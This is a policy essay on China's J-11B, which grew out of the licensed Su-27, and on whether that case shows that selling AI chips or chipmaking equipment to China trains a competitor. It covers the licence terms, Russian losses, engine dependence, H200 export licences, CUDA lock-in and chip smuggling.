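# China's J-11B copy of the Su-27 as a warning about licensing AI technology

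## The Su-27 licence and the making of the J-11B

Some people argue that a country that sells or licenses advanced technology to a rival teaches that rival to do without the seller and eventually to compete with it. Much of this happened with China's J-11B fighter, which grew out of a Russian licence to build the Su-27. People now make the same kind of argument against selling AI chips to China or sharing AI models with it.

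The Sukhoi Design Bureau developed the Su-27, a twin-engined fighter that entered Soviet service in 1985. In the mid-1990s Russia agreed to let the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation, a state-owned manufacturer in north-east China, build 200 of them. Shenyang assembled about half that number under the name J-11. It then turned to its own version, the J-11B, which had Chinese radar and electronics instead of Russian ones, and Russian officials called it a copy.

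"Licence" has two meanings in this debate. A production licence is permission, with documents and technical help, to manufacture another firm's design. An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled product abroad, and by itself it gives the buyer no right or ability to make the product. Shenyang bought a production licence. Russian arms makers then also needed export licences. *Russian Arms Transfers to East Asia in the 1990s*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how the government decided which companies could sell weapons abroad and gave seven more that right in February 1996, the month Russia announced the Su-27 deal. Government licences for the sale of AI chips are also export licences.

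Shenyang began by assembling knock-down kits, which are sets of parts shipped by the original maker. Reverse engineering (working out how to make a product by studying examples of it) came later, mainly for equipment that the production licence left out.

### Why both sides wanted the deal

Western governments cut off arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989. According to SIPRI, the Chinese air force then had some 5,000 obsolete combat aircraft, most of them derived from old Soviet designs such as the MiG-19 and MiG-21. *China's Arms Acquisitions from Abroad* (Gill and Kim, 1995) lists the Western isolation of China, the Soviet collapse and the repair of relations between Beijing and Moscow among the events that opened the way to Russian weapons. China bought 48 finished Su-27s before it decided to build the type at home, according to *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders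 and Wiseman, 2011), a history of Chinese military aviation from the US National Defense University. The finished aircraft strengthened the air force quickly, but Chinese manufacturers learned very little from them.

Russia's government could no longer afford to buy many weapons for its own forces, and Blank (1997), in *The Dynamics of Russian Weapon Sales to China*, describes exports as essentially the arms industry's only remaining income. But China usually paid only 20 to 30 percent of a contract in hard currency and the rest in consumer goods, which Russian factories struggled to resell. A licence suited China because it required less hard currency than buying finished aircraft. Moscow had hoped to sell another 100 to 150 complete fighters before granting one, according to Jamestown Foundation's *China to Produce Russian Fighter Jets in $2 Billion Deal*, a news report from February 1996.

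Mikhail Simonov, the general director of Sukhoi, seems to have pushed the Russian government into the deal. Saunders and Wiseman write that he negotiated the agreement without Moscow's approval and presented it to President Boris Yeltsin's government as a fait accompli. According to Blank, Simonov wanted money for a new fighter, the Su-37, which the state would not fund. The government accepted the deal for fear of angering China.

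The story is plausible, but the accounts of it depend on a single article, published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on 18 July 1996. Saunders and Wiseman rely on Blank, who relies on that article, as does the Jamestown Foundation's *Su-27 Deal with China Not All That Moscow Wanted?*. The licence talks were also not secret. The journalist Alexander Velovich reported on them while they were going on, and wrote that Russia did not oppose a licence but wanted to sell more finished aircraft first. The state arms trader, Rosvooruzhenie, reportedly finalised the deal. Simonov probably conceded the licence before his government had secured the larger order it wanted in return.

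### The terms

Shenyang received the right to build 200 Su-27SKs, the single-seat export model. Aviation Week's *Shenyang J-11/J-15/J-16* gives the licence a term of 15 years. Shenyang could not export the aircraft without Russian consent, and it had to fit them with Russian engines, radar and avionics (onboard electronics), which it was not allowed to make itself. This protected Russia because, as long as Shenyang depended on these systems, Russia could halt production by stopping deliveries.

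From the start, the arrangement allowed China to make most of the rest of the aircraft. According to Flight International, Sukhoi's plant at Komsomolsk-on-Amur would eventually supply about 30 percent of the content, including engines and avionics, so both parties expected Shenyang to learn to make the other 70 percent.

Russia went ahead with the licence knowing that China might copy the aircraft. Blank reports that Russian aviation experts warned in 1996 that China could change the design slightly, produce it as a Chinese aircraft and then compete with Russia for export orders. They added that the licence gave China specialised methods for making titanium structural parts, so it could continue production even if Russia refused to supply components. SIPRI also describes reverse engineering as one of Russia's original concerns.

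Sources date the deal to 1995 or 1996 because it had several stages. Rosvooruzhenie reportedly finalised it in December 1995, and the commander of the Russian air force, Pyotr Deinekin, announced it on 2 February 1996. Yeltsin was to approve it formally during a visit to Beijing that spring.

Sources disagree on the price. SIPRI gives $2 billion. domain-b's *AeroIndia 2009* (2009), a report on an Indian business news site, gives $2.5 billion, and Saunders and Wiseman give $2.7 billion, taken from a defence website. FAS's *J-11 [Su-27 FLANKER]*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, lists both an agreement worth $2.2 billion and a contract cost of $1.5 billion, made up of $650 million for technical documents and $850 million for parts, instruments and equipment.

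The estimates probably differ partly because the writers counted different things. Velovich described a $2 billion deal that would also include further deliveries of finished Su-27s, whereas the smaller FAS figure covers only documents and parts. Payment in consumer goods would make any dollar value even less precise. The lowest figure in circulation, $1.2 billion, looks like a mistake, because in Blank's account it is the export income that Russian factories stood to lose through the deal.

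### From kits to finished aircraft

Shenyang received the manufacturing documents in 1997, together with complete kits for its first two aircraft. Both flew at the end of 1998, but their workmanship was so poor that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. According to FAS, Shenyang had completed no others by late 1999. Saunders and Wiseman count only five aircraft in the first three years of production. The factory had the drawings and the parts but lacked tacit knowledge, the manufacturing and design skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey.

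Output then rose, and Saunders and Wiseman count 20 more aircraft by 2003. The Komsomolsk plant put less into the kits with each batch as Shenyang became able to make the parts itself. *2.3 Air Force Systems*, a survey of Chinese military aircraft written around the start of 2004, cites Russian sources as saying that by 2002 Shenyang's aircraft were better finished than Komsomolsk's own. They credited modern tooling from Europe, Japan and the United States, so the improvement also depended on foreign help beyond the Russian licence.

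By late 2004 Shenyang had received 105 kits and delivered 95 aircraft to the air force. Sources disagree on how many it had finished by earlier dates. If only 25 aircraft were complete in 2003, Shenyang must have finished about 70 more in little over a year, several times the capacity of 15 to 20 a year that FAS gives. *2.3 Air Force Systems* reports at least 48 aircraft by late 2002 and another 48 about a year later, which also exceeds that capacity but gives almost the same total. The exact speed of Shenyang's learning is therefore uncertain, but its extent is clear, since within about six years of botching two aircraft built from complete kits, Shenyang had produced nearly a hundred.

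### The aircraft China built next

In mid-2002, when the licensed line had only just reached good quality, Shenyang displayed a mock-up of a J-11 able to attack ground and sea targets as well as other aircraft. It is less certain than later accounts suggest that this was the first appearance of the J-11B, because the mock-up carried Russian missiles and Sukhoi was then offering its own upgrade. Russian sources were also describing a separate Shenyang project that fits the J-11B, with Chinese radar, avionics and missiles, and possibly a Chinese engine. *2.3 Air Force Systems* quotes a Russian official who thought the project would take Shenyang ten years.

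Shenyang took about half that time. According to Saunders and Wiseman, it needed four years to produce three prototypes and another two to build a two-seat variant. Production aircraft began entering service in 2007.

The J-11B kept the Su-27's basic airframe, with more composite material, but much of the equipment inside was new, including the radar and the fuel, hydraulic, braking and power-supply systems. It carried the Chinese PL-12 air-to-air missile. It also had a broader role than the Su-27SK, which was built to fight other aircraft and could attack ground targets only with unguided bombs and rockets.

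Sources in the Chinese defence industry told reporters that roughly 90 percent of the J-11B's parts and subsystems were of Chinese design. These sources had an interest in giving a high number, and the figure counts a brake and a radar equally. The engine is a stronger reason for caution, since early J-11Bs used the Russian AL-31F and a Chinese replacement became dependable only later. Saunders and Wiseman give another reason for doubt: from 2008, Russian authorities in the Transbaikal region, near the Chinese border, arrested several Chinese citizens for trying to smuggle out Su-27 spare parts. This evidence is weak, because the parts could have been for the dozens of Russian-built Su-27s that China also flew.

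"Copy" is thus a fair word for the airframe but less so for the electronics, where Chinese engineers combined reverse engineering with newer designs meant to improve on the Russian originals.

### Whether China broke the contract

Saunders and Wiseman state flatly that China violated the licence. They write that Russia did not object to locally made airframe parts, and that the violation began when China developed its own versions of the withheld systems. They take the licence terms from a specialist periodical, not the contract, but their account matches the planned division of work between Shenyang and Komsomolsk.

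The problem was that China put its own systems into an airframe that Shenyang had learned to build from Sukhoi. Developing a fighter radar can hardly have been a breach in itself, since China was also doing that for other aircraft. But the J-11B had to have Russian radar and avionics if it counted as a licensed Su-27, and it needed Sukhoi's permission if it counted as a new aircraft. Mikhail Pogosyan, who ran Sukhoi after Simonov, later made the second argument about the J-15, a Chinese naval fighter modelled on a different Sukhoi design. He told FlightGlobal that buyers sign licence agreements and that making a copy without Sukhoi's agreement is illegal.

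Chinese officials offered the practical defence that the licensed model no longer met their air force's needs. Saunders and Wiseman find this odd, given how many older J-8 fighters China still flew. But the Su-27SK was dated by the mid-1990s, and China knew this when it signed the licence. According to the Moscow analyst Ruslan Pukhov, cited by SIPRI, China picked the basic model because it was substantially cheaper than the newer variants. The model's shortcomings were a good reason to stop building it, but they did not give China the right to build a modified version.

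It is unclear who ended the licensed production. In November 2004 the Russian newspaper Vremya Novostei reported that China had suspended it after 95 aircraft. The story is preserved in a forum thread titled *what is this*. Saunders and Wiseman write that Russia cancelled the outstanding kits when it discovered the Chinese version, and domain-b dates the end of the contract to 2006. These accounts are consistent if China stopped production first and Russia later cancelled the rest of the order.

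Pogosyan raised the matter publicly in February 2009 at the Aero India show in Bangalore. The Polish aviation outlet Altair called his remarks the first official Russian admission that China had copied the aircraft unlawfully (*Chińskie podróbki Su-27SK*, 2009), though his quoted words were milder. "We are in discussions with China on this issue," he said, adding that an original is always better than a slightly modified copy. He and the Russian defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, had already pressed Chinese officials over intellectual property at meetings in 2008. Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter that succeeded Rosvooruzhenie, reportedly promised to investigate.

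Alexander Fomin, a senior official in the Russian agency that supervises arms exports, reportedly disagreed, saying that China held licences to produce the aircraft and its components and that the two countries had an intellectual property agreement. Online accounts place the statement at the Farnborough air show in 2009, but Farnborough takes place in even-numbered years, so either the year or the venue is wrong.

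Fomin's statement does not rule out a breach. A 15-year licence sold in 1995 would have run until 2010, so China may well have held a valid licence for the Su-27SK while building an aircraft that the licence did not cover. An intellectual property agreement that followed the 2008 meetings would have come after the J-11B entered production, and could have settled the dispute without showing that the original contract allowed the aircraft. Russian officials also had a commercial reason to be tactful, because they still hoped to sell China the Su-33 for its first aircraft carrier. Most likely, China broke the restriction on the withheld systems, and Russia chose to negotiate rather than enforce it because more sales were possible.

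## What the licence gave China and what it cost Russia

The J-11B is a sound warning against licensing only if Russia lost more than it earned and China could not have built such an aircraft without the licence, and both points are open to dispute.

### Russia's losses and earnings

Russia had delivered 105 of the planned 200 kits when the deal collapsed. Even at the highest reported price, $2.7 billion for all 200 aircraft, the 95 undelivered kits would account for less than $1.3 billion. Russia probably lost less than that on them, since part of the price was for technical documents that Shenyang already had. Saunders and Wiseman also count lost future revenue, because a J-11 with Chinese systems would not need Russian parts.

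Arms sales to China as a whole brought in much more. Saunders and Wiseman cite a US Defense Department estimate that Russia delivered weapons worth $7 billion to $10 billion to China between 1990 and 2002, though only part of that came from the licence. Chinese orders also helped keep Russian arms factories working.

China kept buying finished fighters from Russia after the licence was granted, 104 of them by 2004. Eighty were Su-30MKKs, a two-seat relative of the Su-27 with more modern electronics, which arrived in 2000 and 2001. The other 24, a version for attacking ships, arrived in 2004. China wanted better aircraft sooner than its own engineers could supply them, partly because the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 had made a war over the island seem possible. Until 2004, Russia therefore had both the income from the licence and about as many orders for finished fighters as it had hoped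 for before granting it.

Relations worsened after that. Saunders and Wiseman wrote in 2011 that Russia had refused since 2006 to make any substantive agreement to transfer military aviation technology. Russian officials repeatedly cited the broken contract as a reason not to let China produce another Russian aircraft. The breach probably also helped stall a Chinese order for transport and tanker aircraft.

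Yet Russia went on selling China air-defence missiles and large numbers of jet engines, and in November 2010 it said it was willing to sell the Su-35, a heavily modernised Su-27. It still wanted to sell finished products but had become unwilling to share the means of producing them. The J-11B was only one reason for this reluctance. Saunders and Wiseman also mention a more general fear of Chinese competition in export markets and concern about China's long-term intentions.

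### Arms sales after the J-11B

In 2015 Russia sold China 24 Su-35s and six S-400 air-defence systems for a total of $5 billion, according to Asia Times' *Chinese tech theft frustrates Russians* (2019). Mikhail Pogosyan had publicly raised the copying of the Su-27 in 2009, and by the time of the Su-35 talks he was running United Aircraft Corporation, the state group that includes Sukhoi. He said he was not worried about China copying the Su-35, because nobody makes progress by copying an aircraft that is already four or five years old (Avionews' *UAC is not concerned about possible copying of its Su-35 aircraft*). He was trying to win an order, so the remark is weak evidence of what he expected.

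Other Russian officials kept complaining. In December 2019 Yevgeny Livadny, head of intellectual property at the state arms group Rostec, said there had been more than 500 cases of unauthorised copying of Russian equipment in 17 years. That figure covers all countries, and he did not give China's share. The Russian news agency TASS quoted him as saying China had copied aircraft engines, Sukhoi fighters, carrier aircraft and several air-defence systems. Russia was selling China many weapons at the time, and had supplied 70 percent of its arms imports between 2014 and 2018, according to EurAsian Times' *Furious Russia Blasts China Over Unauthorized Copying Of Russian Military Hardware*.

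The trade then shrank. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a SIPRI fact sheet by George, Djokic and colleagues (2026), reports that China's imports of major arms fell by 72 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25. Russia still supplied 66 percent of what remained, so the Russian researcher Ivan Grachev exaggerated when he said, in www1.ru's *China Accused of Copying Russian Fighters* (2025), that China now buys nothing from Russia.

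The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, links the fall in imports to China's preference for domestic production (*New Trends in Arms Transfers*). Opponents of licensing would predict such a fall, but it came some 20 years after the Su-27 deal and involves every type of weapon. The J-11B explains much less of Russia's wider decline as an exporter, for which Russia's war in Ukraine is a more obvious cause. Russian arms exports to all countries fell by 64 percent over the same period, and George and colleagues attribute this largely to lower deliveries to Algeria and Egypt as well as China.

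In 1996, Russian experts feared rival exports from China. These had not appeared by 2011, when Saunders and Wiseman found that China had made no effort to sell any J-11 abroad. China has nevertheless become a rival exporter. It accounted for 5.6 percent of world arms exports in 2021–25, against Russia's 6.8 percent. At the end of 2025, foreign buyers had about 90 Chinese combat aircraft on order and at least 68 Russian ones.

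So far the two countries mostly supply different customers, since 61 percent of China's arms exports go to Pakistan and 48 percent of Russia's go to India. Both sell to Algeria, which bought 39 percent of its imported arms from Russia and 27 percent from China. These figures don't link China's export sales to the J-11.

### The engine

By 2008, when the J-11B was in service, China had replaced the radar and much of the avionics that Russia had withheld. The engine was much harder to replace. The Su-27's AL-31F is a turbofan, a type of jet engine. Only a handful of companies can make turbofans to the standard of a modern fighter, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter.

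China's substitute for the Russian AL-31F engine was the WS-10A, which Saunders and Wiseman think probably came from substantial reverse engineering. By 2011 it nearly matched the AL-31F's performance but took twice as long to build up thrust, a delay that could kill a pilot who had to restart the engine in flight. Lin Zuoming, the head of China's state aviation group, admitted in 2009 that the engine's quality was unsatisfactory.

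Andrea and Mauro Gilli write in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019) that the J-11's Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Su-27's engines. They add that China spent some $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015.

China also depended on Russian engines for its J-20 stealth fighter. The early prototypes used them, and in 2017 the air force accepted the aircraft with an older Chinese engine that was not powerful enough. At China's main air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display were again flying with Russian engines.

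China later chose an improved engine, the WS-10C, for the J-20. The American defence website Warrior Maven quotes an unnamed insider who said that China could not rely on Russian engines because Russia wanted China to buy more Su-35s in return. The insider added that the Chinese air force was still not satisfied with the WS-10C. This is only one source, but the demand would have fitted Russia's interests, since the engine was the best bargaining tool it had left.

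China's newest fighter therefore depended on Russian engines until at least 2018, 22 years after the licence deal. Russia did not use this dependence to stop the J-11B. Saunders and Wiseman report that the J-11B still relied on imported Russian engines in 2011, two years after Pogosyan had publicly raised the copying. Supplying a vital part gives a supplier power only if it is prepared to stop deliveries, and Russia wanted the sales.

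### Why an example is not enough

China had plenty of AL-31Fs to take apart but still had trouble with the engine. One explanation is Gilli and Gilli's argument that modern weapons have become too complex to copy quickly. They are responding to the older idea of the "advantage of backwardness", that a lagging country can catch up cheaply by using the research of those ahead.

They argue that copying works only if the country doing it can fairly easily acquire the necessary laboratories, factories and skilled staff, and if the original maker's know-how spreads easily and quickly. Both conditions held around 1900, but neither holds for advanced weapons today.

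The number of parts is one reason. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and every additional part can interfere with others. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the American F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

Much of the know-how is also tacit, and no single person has all of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy or defector could pass on only a fraction of what the whole group knew. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left.

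Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all others obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships and had ignored early intelligence about the design, yet it produced comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

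China had far more help in copying American stealth fighters. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs, and it obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. But Gilli and Gilli conclude that the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 after 20 years of work, because it was easier to detect from the side and rear, its engines were weaker, and its flight-control software was faulty.

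They also argue that copying saved China little money. They put the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent, although the prices they cite ($100–120 million against $143 million) work out to 16 to 30 percent.

China started further behind than Germany, which complicates the comparison. The German company Krupp already made better armour plate than its British competitors, whereas China in the 1990s could build only combat aircraft of 1950s and 1960s Soviet design. Some of China's slowness may therefore be due to its starting point rather than the complexity of the aircraft.

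Gilli and Gilli's article quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz as an example of the view they reject, that copying a specific technology is not difficult. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2019), and the Gillis answered them there.

Another critic, Robert Farley, objected that although China was behind the United States in stealth, it was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that being second in stealth may be worth little, since a few loose fasteners can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Their reply is reasonable if the question is whether China can defeat the United States. It matters less to a country deciding whether to sell a licence, because Russia began to lose business as soon as Chinese fighters were good enough for China's own air force.

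Events since 2019 have supported the critics on production. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* (2025) reports an estimate from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, that China was building 120 J-20s a year. The institute wants the United States to buy more fighters, so it has a reason to stress Chinese strength, but even half that number would mean that China had overcome most of its manufacturing problems. At the end of 2024 China also revealed two new combat aircraft not copied from any Western design, according to The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025).

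The quality of the J-20's stealth is harder to judge from outside. According to a US Air Force analysis of June 2026, China still misunderstands how American stealth works because it concentrates on the technology and neglects how stealth fits into a wider air campaign (Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026)). Gilli and Gilli were right that catching up would take decades and a great deal of money, but they were too pessimistic about what China could then do.

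### What Shenyang learned from Russia

After its first two failures, Shenyang took about four years to learn to build the J-11 airframe to a high standard. Russian specialists trained its workers to assemble the aircraft and to make key materials for it, which is help that a thief with the same drawings would not have had. Gilli and Gilli consider this kind of help essential, and write that tacit knowledge passes best between people who meet face to face. They count the J-11 as further evidence that copying is hard, because China struggled with it despite Russian help, but the difficulties they describe were mainly with the engine, which the licence did not cover.

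The contrast between the airframe and the engine does not prove that the training made the difference, since engines are harder to make. China also replaced the radar without a licence, which suggests that it could learn to make some difficult equipment by other means.

Shenyang based the J-15, China's first carrier-based fighter, on a single prototype of the Su-33, the naval version of the Su-27, which Ukraine sold to China around 2000. By the time the J-15 reportedly first flew in August 2009, Shenyang had been assembling Su-27s under licence for years. The J-15 shows that a factory with this experience could copy a closely related aircraft from one example, but it is little evidence of what a factory could do without such a licence and the experience it provided.

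The J-15's defects also fit this explanation. Its engines were so weak that it could take off from a carrier's ramp only with half its fuel or fewer missiles, and faults in its flight-control software caused several fatal accidents. Russian training at Shenyang had not covered how to build engines or write such software.

The J-10 is a better guide to what China could have done without the licence. Another Chinese company, Chengdu, developed this smaller fighter with help from Israel, which drew on its work on the Lavi, a fighter it had cancelled. The J-10 entered service in 2006, before the J-11B. It also needed a Russian engine, but China would have had a modern fighter of its own even if Russia had refused to license the Su-27. Chengdu later built the J-20.

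Without the licence, Shenyang would probably have taken years longer to produce a heavy fighter as good as the J-11B, and the J-15 would have come later too. But China's aircraft industry as a whole had other sources of expertise, and by the 2000s it had far more money than when the deal was signed. Russia could have delayed one Chinese manufacturer by refusing the licence, but it could not have prevented China from becoming a competitor.

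## The argument applied to AI chips

No prominent text on AI policy appears to use the J-11B or the Su-27 licence as its example. Writers usually make the argument in general terms or use another weapon as the example. *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), a chapter from the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China, calls China a successful "fast follower" in military technology and warns that it could take a decisive lead in AI.

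*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), Matt Pottinger's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes the clearest comparison between AI chips and a fighter. Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, asked the committee to imagine a debate about selling China a prototype of the F-47, the next American fighter, so that China could reverse engineer it. He said everyone would laugh, but that the government had in essence taken a step in that direction by letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip built for training and running AI models.

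His example is closer to the J-15, which Shenyang copied from a single prototype, than to the J-11B. The example also has little to do with most of the harms he lists. He expects H200s to help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare and drones, and to help Chinese companies compete with American AI developers. China would get those benefits by running the chips, whether or not it could copy them.

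For AI chips, the argument that a seller trains its own competitor needs four premises:

- China means to replace American chips with its own.
- Buying the chips helps China learn to make them.
- Holding back the best technology will not keep China dependent.
- Refusing to sell would slow China down.

### H200 sales in 2026

On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to allow H200 exports to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a Georgetown University study of the Chinese debate by Wang and Delach, describes the conditions that followed in January. An outside laboratory had to test the chips, and Nvidia could sell China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers. The Chinese government allowed Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, but it also considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with every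 order.

Almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China for months, and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) states that their American licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* gives the location as Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

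At the end of August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products there in its third quarter. On 17 November, after about three months of substantial sales, interim chief executive Colette Kress said they were over. Her announcement came one day after new American export rules and days after Jensen Huang, who had negotiated the arrangement with President Trump, left the company (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

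### Whether China wants to replace Nvidia

Pottinger quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who told Chinese state media in January 2026 that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Wei added that catching up would eventually mean drawing level or even taking the lead. He speaks for an industry that wants government support, so he would be expected to say this. The government's spending is better evidence of China's aims. Pottinger cites an estimated $145 billion for the chip industry since 2014, plus nearly $70 billion set aside in December 2025.

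Chinese opinion on the H200 was divided. Wang and Delach found that supporters of buying it wanted more computing power immediately, because a shortage was slowing the training and use of Chinese AI models. Opponents feared that the United States would cut off supplies again. They also argued that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers when those companies needed orders and experience.

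If the opponents are right, selling H200s would hold back the Chinese competitor. The Su-27 licence had no such effect, because Shenyang both assembled the Russian kits and developed the J-11B, so assembling the kits prepared it to build its own version. Most H200 buyers want the chips to run AI services, and Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, gains no experience from the sale. Alibaba is a partial exception, since it also designs AI chips. China plainly intends to replace Nvidia, but it has limited H200 purchases partly for that reason.

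### What China could learn from a chip

Selling finished chips passes on less knowledge than any other way of selling chip technology. An H200 has about 80 billion transistors. Engineers can strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and work out parts of the design. But the photographs do not show the temperatures, chemicals and timing of the hundreds of steps in the factory, or the methods that keep defects rare enough for most chips to work. The engineers would also need the manufacturing machines. Nvidia itself could not make an H200, because it only designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

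China could take apart the Su-27's engine long before it could build a dependable substitute. Manufacturing is also its main constraint in AI chips. Pottinger quotes Yao Shunyu, chief scientist at Tencent, as saying in January 2026 that "the main bottleneck is production capacity", including the equipment and software for making chips.

The equivalent of the Su-27 deal would be a production licence, under which Nvidia would hand over its design files and TSMC's engineers would train the staff of a Chinese factory until they could make the chip. American policy on the H200 has involved only export licences.

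Sales of chipmaking equipment are much closer to the Su-27 license than sales of finished chips are. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), a former State Department official's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, argues that finished chips give China computing power now, while the machines let it make advanced chips in the future and compete for the world market. The suppliers also service the machines and support the factories that use them, much as Russian technicians helped at Shenyang. Chinese workers then build up tacit knowledge through years of making chips.

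Since 2019, the United States and the Netherlands have blocked China from buying the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Without them, Chinese companies have to make AI chips very inefficiently with older tools, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. But Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China other advanced equipment. Feith also suspects that a gap in the rules lets Chinese companies order advanced chips of their own design from TSMC or Samsung. Such orders would give them practice in designing chips but not in manufacturing them.

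The warning about training a competitor therefore applies with some force to chipmaking equipment and only weakly to the H200.

### Keeping China dependent

Huang and David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, defended H200 sales by arguing that they would keep China reliant on American technology. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, so the United States would keep its lead, earn money from older products and keep Chinese companies using American software. Russia had hoped for something similar when it withheld key systems from the Su-27 licence. In April 2026 Huang said conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

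Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools that works only with Nvidia hardware. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its programs to Huawei's own system, CANN, and test them again. The more it has built on CUDA, the more the move costs. Wang and Delach cite a warning from a 2025 interview in *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, that Nvidia was using CUDA to lock in customers.

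Pottinger calls it "pure fantasy" to think that Chinese leaders would write off their investment in domestic chips and become "addicted" to American ones. Recent American policy has also made dependence look dangerous by showing Chinese buyers that their supply could end without warning. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules, but the Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

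Russia got no obvious leverage from the J-11B's engines because it never stopped supplying them. But a supplier that stops deliveries gives its customer another reason to find a substitute, which is a problem for the dependence strategy.

Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia. ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures, which found projects worth $3.2 billion built around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings, power systems and projects that are only planned, so spending on chips was lower. But the Chinese company Zhipu has trained a model on domestic chips, and the Chinese government has shown no sign of giving up its own chip industry in return for Nvidia's products.

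### Whether refusal slows China

The most common objection to export controls is that they make China build its own chips sooner. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argues that the controls only pushed China to develop its own AI hardware. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without facing comparable controls. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022.

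So far, American AI chips appear to be well ahead of China's. Pottinger cites Chris McGuire, another former US official, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and forecast, from the companies' published plans, that they would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. According to Feith, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went on sale in early 2026, was still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. All three men favour export controls, but Chinese developers also complain of a shortage. Lin Junyang, then a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at no more than 20 percent.

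The gap in output is even greater. Feith uses estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which convert different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H200. By that measure, American companies would produce about 6.9 million B300-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei would produce between 62,000 and 160,000.

By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs about 40 percent as many 16-bit calculations per second as a B300, so the 400,000 H200s that the Chinese government authorised equal about 160,000 B300s. That matches the highest estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output in B300-equivalents and is 2.6 times the lowest. The B300 also has a faster 4-bit mode that the H200 lacks. If the conversion includes this mode, the H200s equal a little over 100,000 B300s, which is still near the middle of the range for Huawei.

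Measured by 16-bit computing power, the full H200 order would have at least doubled China's new supply, even though Huawei will reportedly make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, nearly twice the number of H200s. The H200s and Huawei chips together would still have come to less than 5 percent of American output.

Actual sales were smaller. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, or 32,000 B300-equivalents. Even that is between a fifth and a half of Huawei's annual output.

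Refusing to sell H200s would thus deny China a useful amount of computing power. It would probably do little to slow Huawei, and might help it by removing a competitor. That help is limited as long as equipment controls keep Huawei from making enough chips to meet demand. Kumar and Feith can therefore both be partly right, since a ban on finished chips can help Chinese chipmakers while a ban on chipmaking machines hurts them.

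Smuggling weakens any refusal to sell chips. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and mainly adds memory, so the central estimate is well above the 400,000 H200s that Beijing approved. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through universities and through dealers in Southeast Asia.

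### The JH-7 and the danger from use

The JH-7, a Chinese fighter-bomber that entered air force service in 2004, may be a better analogy for AI chips than the J-11B. China reportedly used American supercomputers to design it, and an article in the online magazine Domino Theory compares AI chips to those supercomputers. In this comparison, China only needs to use the hardware and never has to copy it.

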